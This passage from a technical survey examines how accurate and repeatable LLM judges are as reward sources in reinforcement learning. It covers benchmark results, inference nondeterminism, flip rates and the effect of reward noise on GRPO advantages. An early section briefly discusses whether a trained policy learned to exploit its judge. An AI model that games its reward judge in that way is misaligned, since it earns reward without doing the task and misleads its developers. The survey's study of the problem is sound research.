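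*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports full counts for Qwen2.5-72B, the judge it used for both training rewards and testing. The judge compared the policies' answers to short factual questions with reference answers. On 200 answers, it agreed with the human labels 92% of the time. It rejected 16 of the 120 correct answers and accepted none of the 80 wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.87. Five other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, also accepted none of the wrong answers.

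Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the policy had not learned to exploit the judge, especially since agreement rose from 89% before training to 95% after it. The sample is rather small for that conclusion, and the rise in agreement comes from six answers. A judge that accepts 3.7% of wrong answers would still accept none out of 80 about one time in twenty. Only 36 of the wrong answers came from trained policies, and a judge that accepts about 8% of wrong answers would accept none of those 36 equally often.

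Moussa and colleagues also used a judge, GPT-5.2, but to filter tasks rather than compute rewards. It decided whether the files produced by a reference program were complete and meaningful. The judge agreed with one researcher's labels in 48 of 52 cases, with a kappa of 0.85. In the other four, it rejected output that the researcher accepted, an error that only loses a usable task. The judge accepted none of the bad outputs, but the sample had only about 22 of them, so a false-positive rate as high as 13% could have gone unnoticed.

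The largest of these checks covers citations. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) took a long report on 25 topics, inserted errors into about 60% of its claims, and extracted 624 pairs of a claim and its cited source. For each pair, a judge decides whether the source is relevant and whether it supports the claim. A person reviewed all 1,248 decisions. For example, one claim says that a Taylor series is a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant, but it defines the series as an infinite sum, so it doesn't support the claim.

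Eight LLM judges marked the sources and claims, and most were too strict. According to the human-reviewed labels, 79.3% of the sources were relevant, but the judges passed between 42.9% and 72.0%. Only 18.4% of the claims should have passed for factual support, and the judges wrongly rejected between 18% and 47% of those. They caught at least about 86% of even the subtlest planted errors.

Kappa ranged from 0.32 to 0.64 on relevance and from 0.58 to 0.70 on support, well below the 0.85 in *D3-Gym*. Leung and colleagues also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate. Their best F1 on relevance was 0.908, only slightly above the 0.885 that a judge would get on this sample by passing every source. Six of the eight judges scored below 0.885.

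Two judges with almost the same kappa can make very different errors. On factual support, GPT-5.4-mini has a kappa of 0.58 and GPT-OSS-120B has 0.59. GPT-5.4-mini rejects 18% of supported claims, and its published scores imply that it accepts about 14% of unsupported ones. GPT-OSS-120B rejects 47% of supported claims and accepts about 2% of unsupported ones. This gives GPT-5.4-mini a J of about 0.68 and GPT-OSS-120B a J of about 0.51. In training, GPT-OSS-120B would often give no reward for a sound citation, but it would reward bad citations less often than GPT-5.4-mini.

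### Judges that accept too much

Other studies found the opposite tendency. The clearest comparison in the survey by Gupta and Joshi tested a rule and an LLM verifier on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rule rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of 0.90. The LLM verifier rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50. At those rates, on problems that the policy solves one time in ten, nearly four out of five of the responses that the LLM verifier accepted would be wrong.

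Rubric judges can also be lenient. Gupta and Joshi describe a weak judge that wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria on medical questions and 19.8% on science questions. It wrongly denied 6.8% and 4.4% of met criteria, respectively. They conclude that model-based verifiers lean towards accepting, but mention an exception, a trained reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

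The judges' instructions and the material they graded probably explain much of the difference between these studies and the checks in working systems. The citation prompt told judges to fail any claim that the source contradicted, omitted or left unverifiable. GPT-5.2 had to fail a task if a single requested file was missing or invalid. The factual answers in *Beyond Reasoning* were only a few words long and came with a reference, so a judge had little to mistake for success. A maths response is usually a long argument, and a wrong one may look convincing for most of its length. No study has varied these factors one at a time on the same judge, so this is only a plausible explanation. Still, a zero false-positive rate on short factual answers is poor evidence of how the same judge would perform on proofs or essays.

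### Tests made of difficult cases

Most responses are easy to mark, so an ordinary sample contains few of the cases on which judges differ. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built both an ordinary test and a hard one. The ordinary test has 1,000 questions on mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with a reference answer, one correct response and one wrong response. For the hard test, they generated about 1.45 million responses, had five language models mark them, and kept cases on which the models split three to two. People then labelled a sample of these and discarded unsuitable cases, which left 1,000 responses, 709 of them wrong.

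| Judge | Accuracy, ordinary test | Accuracy, hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Math-Verify (a rule) | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6% | 87.9% |

On the ordinary test, several judges score above 95%, but Math-Verify does badly because half of the questions have multiple-choice or free-text answers, which it was not designed to compare. On the hard test, GPT-4o scores less than two points higher than it would by rejecting every answer. Math-Verify scores higher than GPT-4o there, probably because it rejects most answers and most of the answers in that test are wrong.

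The selection exaggerates the drop for models such as Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, which were among the five whose disagreements defined the hard test. The scores of GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B and CompassVerifier-32B, which were not among the five, are a fairer guide. Yan and colleagues attribute the large share of wrong responses to larger models' tendency to accept incorrect answers.

In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1.3 million responses and discarded those on which three small judges agreed. They had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, mark the rest several times with different prompts, then gave the cases still in dispute to human annotators. On the resulting test, GPT-4o was right 76.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 81.1%. GPT-4.1 did worst in mathematics, at 66.6%, against 88.4% in science. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones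 may do better on the same cases.

LLM judges often make simple errors. If a question has several numbers as its answer, judges tend to reject a response that lists them in a different order, although the order rarely matters. They also reject expressions that would match the reference after simplification. GPT-4o graded 96.9% of responses correctly when the answer was a whole number but only 78.1% when it was an equation.

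Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 18 LLM judges on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, ranged from 55.7% to 84.8%, equivalent to a Youden's J of 0.11 to 0.70.

### What changes a judge's accuracy

LLM judges are much more accurate when they are given a reference answer. When Yan and colleagues reran the ordinary test without references in the prompt, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, and most other models lost between 5 and 19 points. Half the responses in that test are correct, so J is twice the accuracy minus 1, and Qwen3-32B's J fell from 0.92 to 0.58. Without a reference, the judge has to work out whether the response is right instead of just comparing two answers, which may be as hard as solving the problem.

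A judge without a reference answer may get worse as the policy gets better. Gupta and Joshi report that the true-negative rate of one such verifier fell from 0.68 to 0.17 when the responses came from stronger models, presumably because their mistakes are harder to spot. At that rate, Youden's J (the true-positive rate plus the true-negative rate, minus 1) cannot exceed 0.17 even if the verifier accepts every correct response. The verifier also rejected 49.0% of the correct responses in the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest quarter. These figures come from fixed sets of responses, and nobody has yet tracked the same decline in a judge during reinforcement learning.

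Larger judges score higher, but only up to a point. On the ordinary test, scores rose from 81.1% for the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to 92.0% at 4 billion, 94.0% at 8 billion and 95.8% at 32 billion, but the 235-billion-parameter model scored 93.8%. On the hard test, all of these except the smallest scored between 70% and 73%. In the *ParaAgent* check, a 27-billion-parameter judge matched the much larger one on quality but was 7 points worse on faithfulness. In the citation benchmark, the price per decision varied by a factor of 49 and did not predict accuracy. GPT-5-mini, the third cheapest of the eight judges, did best on relevance.

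Training a model specifically to verify answers can improve accuracy more than using a larger model. On the test by Liu and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model without this training scored 57.9%, while their trained verifier of the same size scored 87.5%, ahead of GPT-4.1. Most of the gain seems to come from training on ordinary labelled examples, which alone raised the score to 84.0%. Adding rewritten formulas and examples of known errors accounted for the rest.

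The comparison is somewhat biased towards the trained verifiers, because their training data came from the same collection process as the test and the general models had to give a verdict without reasoning first. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 92.6% on the ordinary responses in VerifyBench, which another team collected. This was below Qwen3-32B without verifier training, but the trained version tied for first place on that team's hard cases. Specialised training therefore appears to help mainly with disputed cases and unfamiliar conventions.

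Prompt wording can matter as much as the choice of model. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B was 78.5% accurate on VerifyBench's hard cases with their own prompt and about 15 points less accurate with the benchmark's prompt. In the citation benchmark, the relevance prompt asked whether the source supplied "supporting information for the claims", which overlaps with the separate question about support. Judges most often disagreed about relevance when a source was on the right topic but contradicted the claim. A clearer prompt might remove many of those disagreements.

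### How reliable are the labels?

The samples are small, so chance alone could move the results by several percentage points. The 48 agreements out of 52 (92%) in *D3-Gym* have a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 97%. Most of these comparisons also use only one verdict per response, so they can't separate errors that a judge would repeat from errors that it might not make if asked again.

Human annotators also make mistakes and disagree with each other, which limits how high a judge can score. Suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong and that a judge is right 95% of the time, with errors independent of those in the labels. The judge will match the labels on only about 90.5% of cases. This effect can't be estimated with just one annotator, as in *D3-Gym*, or one reviewer, as in the citation benchmark. Yan and colleagues had at least two people label every response and another person settle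 disagreements. That should improve the labels, but cases the annotators disagreed on still count the same as cases they found obvious when accuracy is measured against the final labels.

Test designers also remove cases that people would find difficult. Liu and colleagues excluded proofs, open-ended questions and numerical answers with unclear tolerances. These exclusions are reasonable for a test of answer matching, but they mean that the scores do not apply to essays and other open-ended work, where developers most need a judge.

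Some apparent errors are disagreements about the grading rules. Liu and colleagues instruct their verifier to reject an equivalent formula if the question asked for a simplified one. A grader who checks only whether the mathematics is right would accept it. Developers who adopt a judge therefore need labels that follow their own grading rules.

Because human labels are expensive, many studies use stronger models in their place. For example, the error rates for the weak rubric judge measure how often it disagrees with a panel of frontier models. If the judge and the panel both credit the same bad response, the mistake counts as agreement.

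Models helped produce the labels in the citation benchmark. A council of six models labelled every case, then the human reviewer checked the council's decisions and settled the 378 that were not unanimous. Two of the council's models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the eight judges tested. GPT-5-mini ranked first on relevance and Opus 4.6 ranked first on support. Leung and colleagues argue that this overlap does not account for their findings on cost and quality. On the 378 contested cases, GPT-5-mini still ranked first on relevance, but GPT-5.4-mini, which was not involved in the labelling, ranked first on support instead of Opus 4.6. The differences between judges on support were within the margin of error.

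A panel of models helps less than its size suggests if its members make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges. Under a common formula for the effective number of votes, $n/(1 + (n-1)\rho)$, that corresponds to an average correlation $\rho$ of about 0.44 between the judges' errors.

In the citation benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed even more closely, giving the same verdict on 93.6% of decisions despite coming from different companies. Their published scores imply that each matched the human-reviewed labels on only about 83% or 84% of decisions. Both must therefore have disagreed with the label on the same roughly 13% of decisions, whereas independent errors would have coincided on less than 3%. In some of these cases, the models may have interpreted the ambiguous relevance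 question the same way while the reviewer interpreted it differently. Their agreement does not show which interpretation was intended.

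## Does a judge give the same verdict when asked again?

Of the two judges described earlier, each right 90% of the time, the steady one always errs on the same responses, so it agrees with itself 100% of the time. The erratic one errs independently on every call, so two of its verdicts on the same response agree only 82% of the time.

Asking five times and taking the majority leaves the steady judge at 90%, because it gives the same wrong verdict five times. The erratic judge's majority is right whenever at least three of the five verdicts are right, and the probability of that is

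$$10(0.9)^3(0.1)^2 + 5(0.9)^4(0.1) + (0.9)^5 \approx 0.991$$

Repeated calls also give a minimum error rate for the judge without any human labels. If a question has one right verdict and the judge gives two different ones, at least one is wrong, so a judge whose repeated verdicts disagree 18% of the time must be wrong at least 9% of the time. Repeated calls don't give a maximum error rate, because a judge that always gives the same verdict on a question could still be wrong on every question.

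### How the same scores lead to different verdicts

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these logits into probabilities and then draws a token at random. If $z_i$ is the logit of token *i*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that the developer chooses. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between the logits and a high one flattens them.

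Suppose a judge replies only YES or NO, and for some response the logit for YES is 1.39 higher than the logit for NO. At a temperature of 1, the probability of YES is 80%, so two verdicts on this response differ 32% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of YES rises to 94% and two verdicts differ 11% of the time. The formula for these probabilities is undefined at zero, so the software picks the token with the highest logit, which here is always YES. It would also pick YES if that logit were only slightly higher, so a verdict at temperature zero doesn't show how close the decision was.

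Many judges write an explanation before their verdict, which gives random sampling more chances to change the verdict. One explanation might mention a missing step that another leaves out. The probability of YES is then an average over all the explanations the judge could have written.

A developer can also keep the temperature above zero and fix the random draws with a seed, a number from which the software generates them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of this for SGLang, a program that serves language models, in which the same logits and seed always produce the same token. But a seed controls only the sampling, and the logits can vary between runs, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out.

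### Why temperature zero isn't enough

Computers round the result of each addition to a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the total. For example, $(10^{20} + 1) - 10^{20}$ gives 0 in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, because the 1 is lost when the computer rounds the first sum. Subtracting the large numbers first gives 1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer.

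The company Thinking Machines Lab argued in September 2025 that the variation arises mainly because the batch size changes with the load on the server (quoted in Willison, 2025). A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, so the same request may be processed alone at one moment and with thirty others the next. The company argued that these changes matter more than the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work, which people had often blamed.

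Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* that the batch size matters because it determines the fastest way to divide up a sum. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor, use whichever way is fastest. A kernel might add a list from start to finish for one batch size, and split it into parts and combine their totals for another. Each method gives the same result every time, but the two results can differ slightly. Some models also send each token to only a few of their sub-networks, which have limited capacity. According to *DiFR* (2025), other requests in the batch can then influence which sub-networks process a token.

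These differences are usually too small to change which token has the highest logit. When they do, the rest of the text can change too. Gond and colleagues sent 350 requests to Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again in batches of varying size. In the 80 cases they plotted, the two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but most diverged almost immediately after the first difference. A judge that writes a long explanation is therefore more likely to be affected than one that writes only YES or NO, because rounding can change a one-word verdict only if the two logits are almost equal.

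Deterministic kernels make outputs repeatable by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but they run more slowly. LMSYS tested them by sending Qwen3-8B the same prompts 50 times under different batching conditions. A prompt produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode, while every prompt produced exactly one in deterministic mode.

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test, comparing the complete logits bit by bit in the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program. The tests varied the batch size, the way the server divided a long prompt, whether it computed tokens together or one by one, and whether it reused stored calculations. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic set-ups matched in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every category. A mismatch in the logits does not necessarily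 change a verdict. Qin and colleagues also built a server whose logits matched in all 5,488 of their comparisons.

A team that runs its own judge can make its verdicts fully or nearly repeatable, but a team that pays for a hosted judge usually can't choose the kernels or hardware that repeatability depends on. Even perfect repeatability would not make a borderline verdict more likely to be correct.

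### Repeated trials

The flip rate is the share of a judge's verdicts on the same input that differ from its most common verdict. If the most common verdict appears $n_{\max}$ times in *N* trials, the flip rate is $1 - n_{\max}/N$. A judge that accepts a response in 40 of 50 trials has a flip rate of 20% on that response.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured flip rates on 29 tasks, including writing, coding, mathematics and ethics. Each task came with two responses, and the judge chose the better one or declared a tie. At a temperature of 1, with 50 trials per task, the mean flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Most tasks were much steadier, with median flip rates of 4% and 6%. But each judge had eight tasks with a flip rate above 20%, and GPT-4.1-mini reached 56% on one reasoning task, which is possible only because the judge had three verdicts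 to choose from.

The test was deliberately hard. Both judges are small, older models, and Yagubyan chose pairs in which both responses were good. When the judges scored each response separately, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. A score typically changed by about 0.6 points when a judge scored the same response again, which is more than the average gap between the two responses to a task (0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini).

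At temperature zero, the mean flip rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan suggests that the remaining flips come from the servers, but they could also come from the order of the two responses, which changed at random between trials. A deterministic judge that always preferred the first response would seem to contradict itself about half the time. Some of the drop may also come from using only ten trials at temperature zero. A judge that tossed a fair coin would have an expected flip rate of about 44% over 50 trials, but only 38% over ten.

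*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) avoided the ordering problem by always showing the responses in the same order. It ran four more recent judges ten times on each item, at temperature zero on Google's cloud platform. On the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 benchmarks, the judges compared answers from ten models with those of an older GPT-4 model. On MT-Bench, they scored each answer on its own from 1 to 10, and Ayyagari checked whether the result of comparing two models' scores on a question changed between runs.

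| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | not completed | 14.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 12.2% |

These percentages give the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which is larger than the flip rate as Yagubyan defines it. If one verdict out of ten differs from the rest, the flip rate is 10%, but 9 of the 45 pairs of runs, or 20%, disagree. By Yagubyan's definition, Gemini's 4.9% would be roughly 3.5%.

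On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the comparisons. On the other 12.5%, about 40% of the pairs of runs disagreed. A quarter of these inconsistent comparisons had a single dissenting verdict, and half were split 7 to 3 or closer. Majority voting would do little for the closest splits, where Gemini's verdict was close to random, because voting helps only if each verdict is more likely to be right than wrong.

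Claude Haiku's low rates are hard to interpret. In a smaller trial, Ayyagari had it compare two Gemini models of different sizes, and 2.9% of the pairs of runs disagreed, over twenty times the rate on the full Arena-Hard benchmark. The answers may have been closer in quality in the smaller trial, because many of the ten models in the full benchmark could probably beat the old GPT-4 model easily. The output format also changed between the two experiments, which could explain some of the difference.

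Ayyagari did not identify the cause of the variation. The platform may sometimes have returned a stored answer instead of running the judge again, which would make the measured rates too low. Differences in how the platform serves each model could also explain part of the gap between Haiku and the other judges.

### Why averages look steady

Other studies seem to show that temperature hardly matters. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-32B mark sequences of tool calls written by another model. The judge gave a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria, such as whether the model chose the right tools. The researchers then measured how closely these scores matched reference scores computed by a program. Across temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, average agreement varied by at most 0.6 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and at most 0.25 points for another judge,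 GPT-OSS-120B.

A judge's average accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many of its individual verdicts change. Suppose a judge marks 3,800 responses, about the number of records in this benchmark, and effectively tosses a coin on 380 of them. Two runs will disagree on about 190 responses, but the judge will get about half of the 380 right each time, so its accuracy will typically move by only about 0.26 percentage points from run to run. Verma and colleagues' result is good evidence that temperature does not make these judges less accurate overall, but it does not show that they repeat their verdicts on individual responses.

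Ayyagari's rankings show the same effect. Although Gemini's verdicts changed between runs, none of the ten models went from winning to losing against the GPT-4 baseline, and the top three were always the same. Averaging hid less of the inconsistency when models were nearly tied. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the set of top three models on Arena-Hard differed in at least 51% of pairs of runs.

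Rank correlation can hide noise in the same way. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to rate how sycophantic a response was, from −10 for extreme rejection of the user's views to +10 for extreme flattery. To test the judge's stability, the paper had it score 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. Ten of the responses were written to be strongly rejecting, ten neutral and ten strongly sycophantic.

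| Temperature | Mean standard deviation of a response's scores | Median | Rank correlation with intended level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

The scores became about fifteen times more variable but the correlation hardly changed, which is less surprising given how different the responses were. In the full data set, the mean score was −9.2 for strongly rejecting responses, 6.0 for neutral ones and 9.5 for strongly sycophantic ones. Noise of about one point can't do much to reorder groups that far apart, especially as Bohacek and colleagues averaged the five scores before computing the correlation. The noise was also uneven, as the medians show that at least half of the responses got the same score all five times at a temperature of 0.5.

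In reinforcement learning, the responses in a group come from one policy answering one prompt, so they are probably more alike than these were. Each verdict also becomes the reward for one response before any averaging over thousands of cases.

### Changing the order, the wording or the judge

A judge can also reach a different verdict because something about the question has changed. Researchers often report this as inconsistency too, but it has different consequences. If a developer uses the same judge and prompt throughout training, any error caused by the prompt's wording will recur at every step, and running the judge again will not reveal it.

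A judge comparing two answers may change its verdict when their order is swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave judges 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The two verdicts were inconsistent for 25.3% of the pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76.2% with Llama 3 8B. Larger models did better, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of cases in a harder test. In that test, all six answers to each question came from the same model, as they would in a GRPO group.

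These rates combine the effect of order with ordinary re-run noise, because swapping the answers requires a second call. Ayyagari's smaller trial separated the two by running each order ten times. For Claude Haiku, 2.9% of the pairs of runs disagreed in each order. For Gemini, the rate was 6.2% in one order and 7.6% in the other. The same model won overall every time, so the changing verdicts were not caused only by order. However, one of the two models being compared was clearly stronger, and order might matter more between closely matched answers. A judge that scores one response at a time is not affected by answer order.

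Yagubyan reworded the judge's prompt without changing its meaning, but also asked the judge to work step by step. Across ten tasks and two judges, the majority verdict over 20 trials changed in 5 of the 20 task-judge pairs. This is a small sample, and some of the majorities may have been so narrow that they would have changed even with the original prompt. Verma and colleagues compared a free-form prompt with a structured one that had a separate scale for each criterion. The structured prompt improved Qwen3-32B's match with the reference scores by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points, far more than any change in temperature did. It improved QwQ-32B's match by 3.9 points on easy tasks but made it slightly worse on hard ones.

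Replacing the judge can change even more verdicts. Yagubyan's two judges reached the same majority verdict on only 22 of the 29 tasks. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked about 13 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders on Arena-Hard, although each judge's ranking was quite stable from run to run. On MT-Bench, they gave average scores of 9.6 and 7.6, respectively. This gap matters when comparing published results, but it would cancel out within a GRPO group if it were the same for every response.

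Some of these disagreements may come from a judge favouring its own answers. Of Ayyagari's four judges, only Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard. But a length limit had cut off some answers, and the judges may have differed in how heavily they penalised that.

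## How does noise in the reward reach the model's updates?

GRPO normally scores each response only once, so a judge's inconsistency directly affects the advantages. Suppose a judge gives four of eight equally good responses 0.80 and the other four 0.81, but would assign these scores differently on another run. The mean is 0.805 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1 and +1. A perfect verifier would produce the same advantages for four wrong and four correct answers to a maths problem.

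The eight scores alone don't show whether they differ because of the responses or by chance. Finding out requires separating two quantities, both of which researchers call reward variance.

### Two kinds of reward variance

Let $m_i$ be the average score that a judge would give response *i* over many independent calls, and let $e_i$ be the difference between one actual score and that average. The reward used in training is $r_i = m_i + e_i$.

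Response spread is the variance of $m_i$ across the responses the policy might write to a prompt. Training depends on it, because an update can favour some responses over others only if their expected rewards differ. Re-scoring variance is the variance of $e_i$ when the judge scores the same response repeatedly. This variance carries no information about which response is better.

The error $e_i$ averages zero for every response, whatever its $m_i$, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

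$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(r)}_{\text{observed variance}} = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(m)}_{\text{response spread}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(e)]}_{\text{re-scoring variance}}$$

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the response spread divided by the re-scoring variance. Thomson Reuters trained a model for legal and other professional work, and the report on it, *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), uses the same decomposition to screen judges before training. *Thomson* defines the SNR with standard deviations, so its figure is the square root of the one used here. Both definitions give 1 when signal and noise are equal. The method assumes that the judge's calls are independent, which they are not if a server returns stored verdicts.

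If a judge accepts half of a policy's responses with a probability of 80% and the other half with a probability of 40%, the mean reward is 0.6. Each response's expected reward is 0.2 away from that mean, so the response spread is 0.2² = 0.04. The re-scoring variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for one half and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the other, which averages 0.20. The total variance is therefore 0.24, and the SNR is 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2. A deterministic verifier that accepts 60% of the responses also has an observed variance of 0.24, but all of it is response spread. The groups of 0s and 1s that the policy receives would look similar in both cases.

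A verifier can have a high SNR and still be inaccurate. A rule that always rejects "0.5" when the reference is "1/2" has no re-scoring variance, so its mistakes count as response spread. *Thomson* therefore uses the SNR only as a quick first test, and separately checks whether differences in the judge's scores match domain experts' opinions.

### Too little response spread slows learning

A verifier can rank every response correctly and still be a poor source of rewards if those rewards vary too little. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where *V* is the average reward variance at the start of training. Reducing *V* by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. This happens because low variance makes the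 gradient, which sets the direction and size of the update, both small and slow to grow.

They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model with seven reward functions, all adjusted to the same scale. A strong reward model stood in for human preferences and defined the true reward. Accuracy here means how often a reward function correctly ranks two of the policy's own responses.

| Reward function | Reward variance | Accuracy |
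|---|---|---|
| Five trained reward models | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59% to 66% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% |
| True ranking with smaller gaps between scores | 0.11 | 100% |

Training on a reward that kept the true ranking but had smaller gaps between scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the trained reward models worked better than the true reward. After one epoch, improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy. These correlations exclude the true reward, so they rest on only six reward functions, one of which the team built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. Accuracy mattered more as training went on, because with a flawed reward model the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall.

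A trained reward model gives a response the same score each time, so all the reward variance in this experiment came from differences between responses. For a noisy judge, the variance that matters in the theorem also comes from differences in expected reward between responses, because the average update depends only on expected rewards. Adding random numbers to the scores would raise the observed variance without making the policy learn faster.

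The spread of scores across responses also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues show that a reward model can separate one policy's responses well but give nearly equal scores to another's. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an extreme case in a setup where a prompted judge scores the quality of reasoning and a program checks whether the reasoning leads to a successful result. If the judge gives every response in a group the same score, the ranking depends only on the program.

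When a prompt's responses receive similar rewards, other terms can dominate the update. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) trained models on puzzles, web shopping and other tasks, and sorted the prompts into six groups by reward variance. The reward's contribution to the gradient grew with the variance. The contribution from the KL term and a similar term that encourages varied outputs stayed about the same size, so it dominated where the variance was low. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, training mainly on the highest-variance prompts raised the best success rate from 17% to 38%.

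A program computes the rewards in Sokoban, so high variance reflects real differences in how the attempts turned out. Wang and colleagues point out that variance can also come from noise in the evaluation. With an LLM judge, the same filter for high variance might select the prompts on which the judge's scores are least consistent.

### What binary errors do on average

When rewards are only 0 or 1, the average effect of errors takes a simple form. Let *t* be the true reward of a response, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward is the true-positive rate (TPR) for a correct response and the false-positive rate (FPR) for a wrong one. Because Youden's J is TPR − FPR, one formula covers both cases:

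$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid t] = \text{FPR} + J\,t$$

If the policy is correct with probability *p*, its average reward is $\text{FPR} + Jp$. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid t] - \mathbb{E}[r] = J\,(t - p)$$

The constant FPR has disappeared, and J multiplies what remains. Before the division by the standard deviation, the average lead of correct responses over wrong ones under a verifier with a J of 0.75 is three quarters of what it would be under a perfect verifier. A verifier that rejects 20% of correct responses and accepts 5% of wrong ones has the same average effect as one that rejects 5% of correct responses and accepts 20% of wrong ones.

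The derivation assumes that errors are independent of one another and that, for a given prompt, their probability depends only on whether the response is correct. Every correct response must have the same chance of being rejected, and every wrong response must have the same chance of being accepted. A judge that favours long or confident answers doesn't meet this condition.

The division brings the false-positive rate back in. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average gap between the advantages of correct and wrong responses becomes

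$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = \text{FPR} + Jp$$

where *q* is the share of responses that the verifier accepts. The table applies this to a judge that accepts 95% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones. It assumes that the judge makes its errors afresh on every call and that the groups are large.

| Correct responses | Response spread | Re-scoring variance | SNR | Advantage gap with this judge | Advantage gap with a perfect verifier |
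|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.051 | 0.149 | 0.34 | 1.68 | 3.33 |
| 50% | 0.141 | 0.104 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 0.051 | 0.059 | 0.86 | 2.27 | 3.33 |

J is 0.75 in every row, but the noise shrinks the gap most on hard problems. The gap is 76% of what a perfect verifier would give when the policy is right half the time, but only 50% when it is right one time in ten. On the hard problems, most accepted responses are false positives, which increase the standard deviation, so dividing by it shrinks the gap further.

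Rad and colleagues turn the formula into a simplified model of training that leaves out clipping and the KL term. In this model, the direction of learning depends only on the sign of J. If J is positive, the share of wrong responses eventually falls to zero, and noise only slows the fall. They tested this prediction by injecting errors into programming rewards. The slowdown can be large late in training, when the share of wrong responses falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ with a perfect verifier but only $1/t$ with a constant false-negative rate, where *t* is now training time. Without false negatives, nearly all rewards in a group become 1 as the policy improves, so the standard deviation shrinks and dividing by it enlarges the remaining differences. False negatives keep the standard deviation from shrinking, which removes this boost.

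### Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies noise

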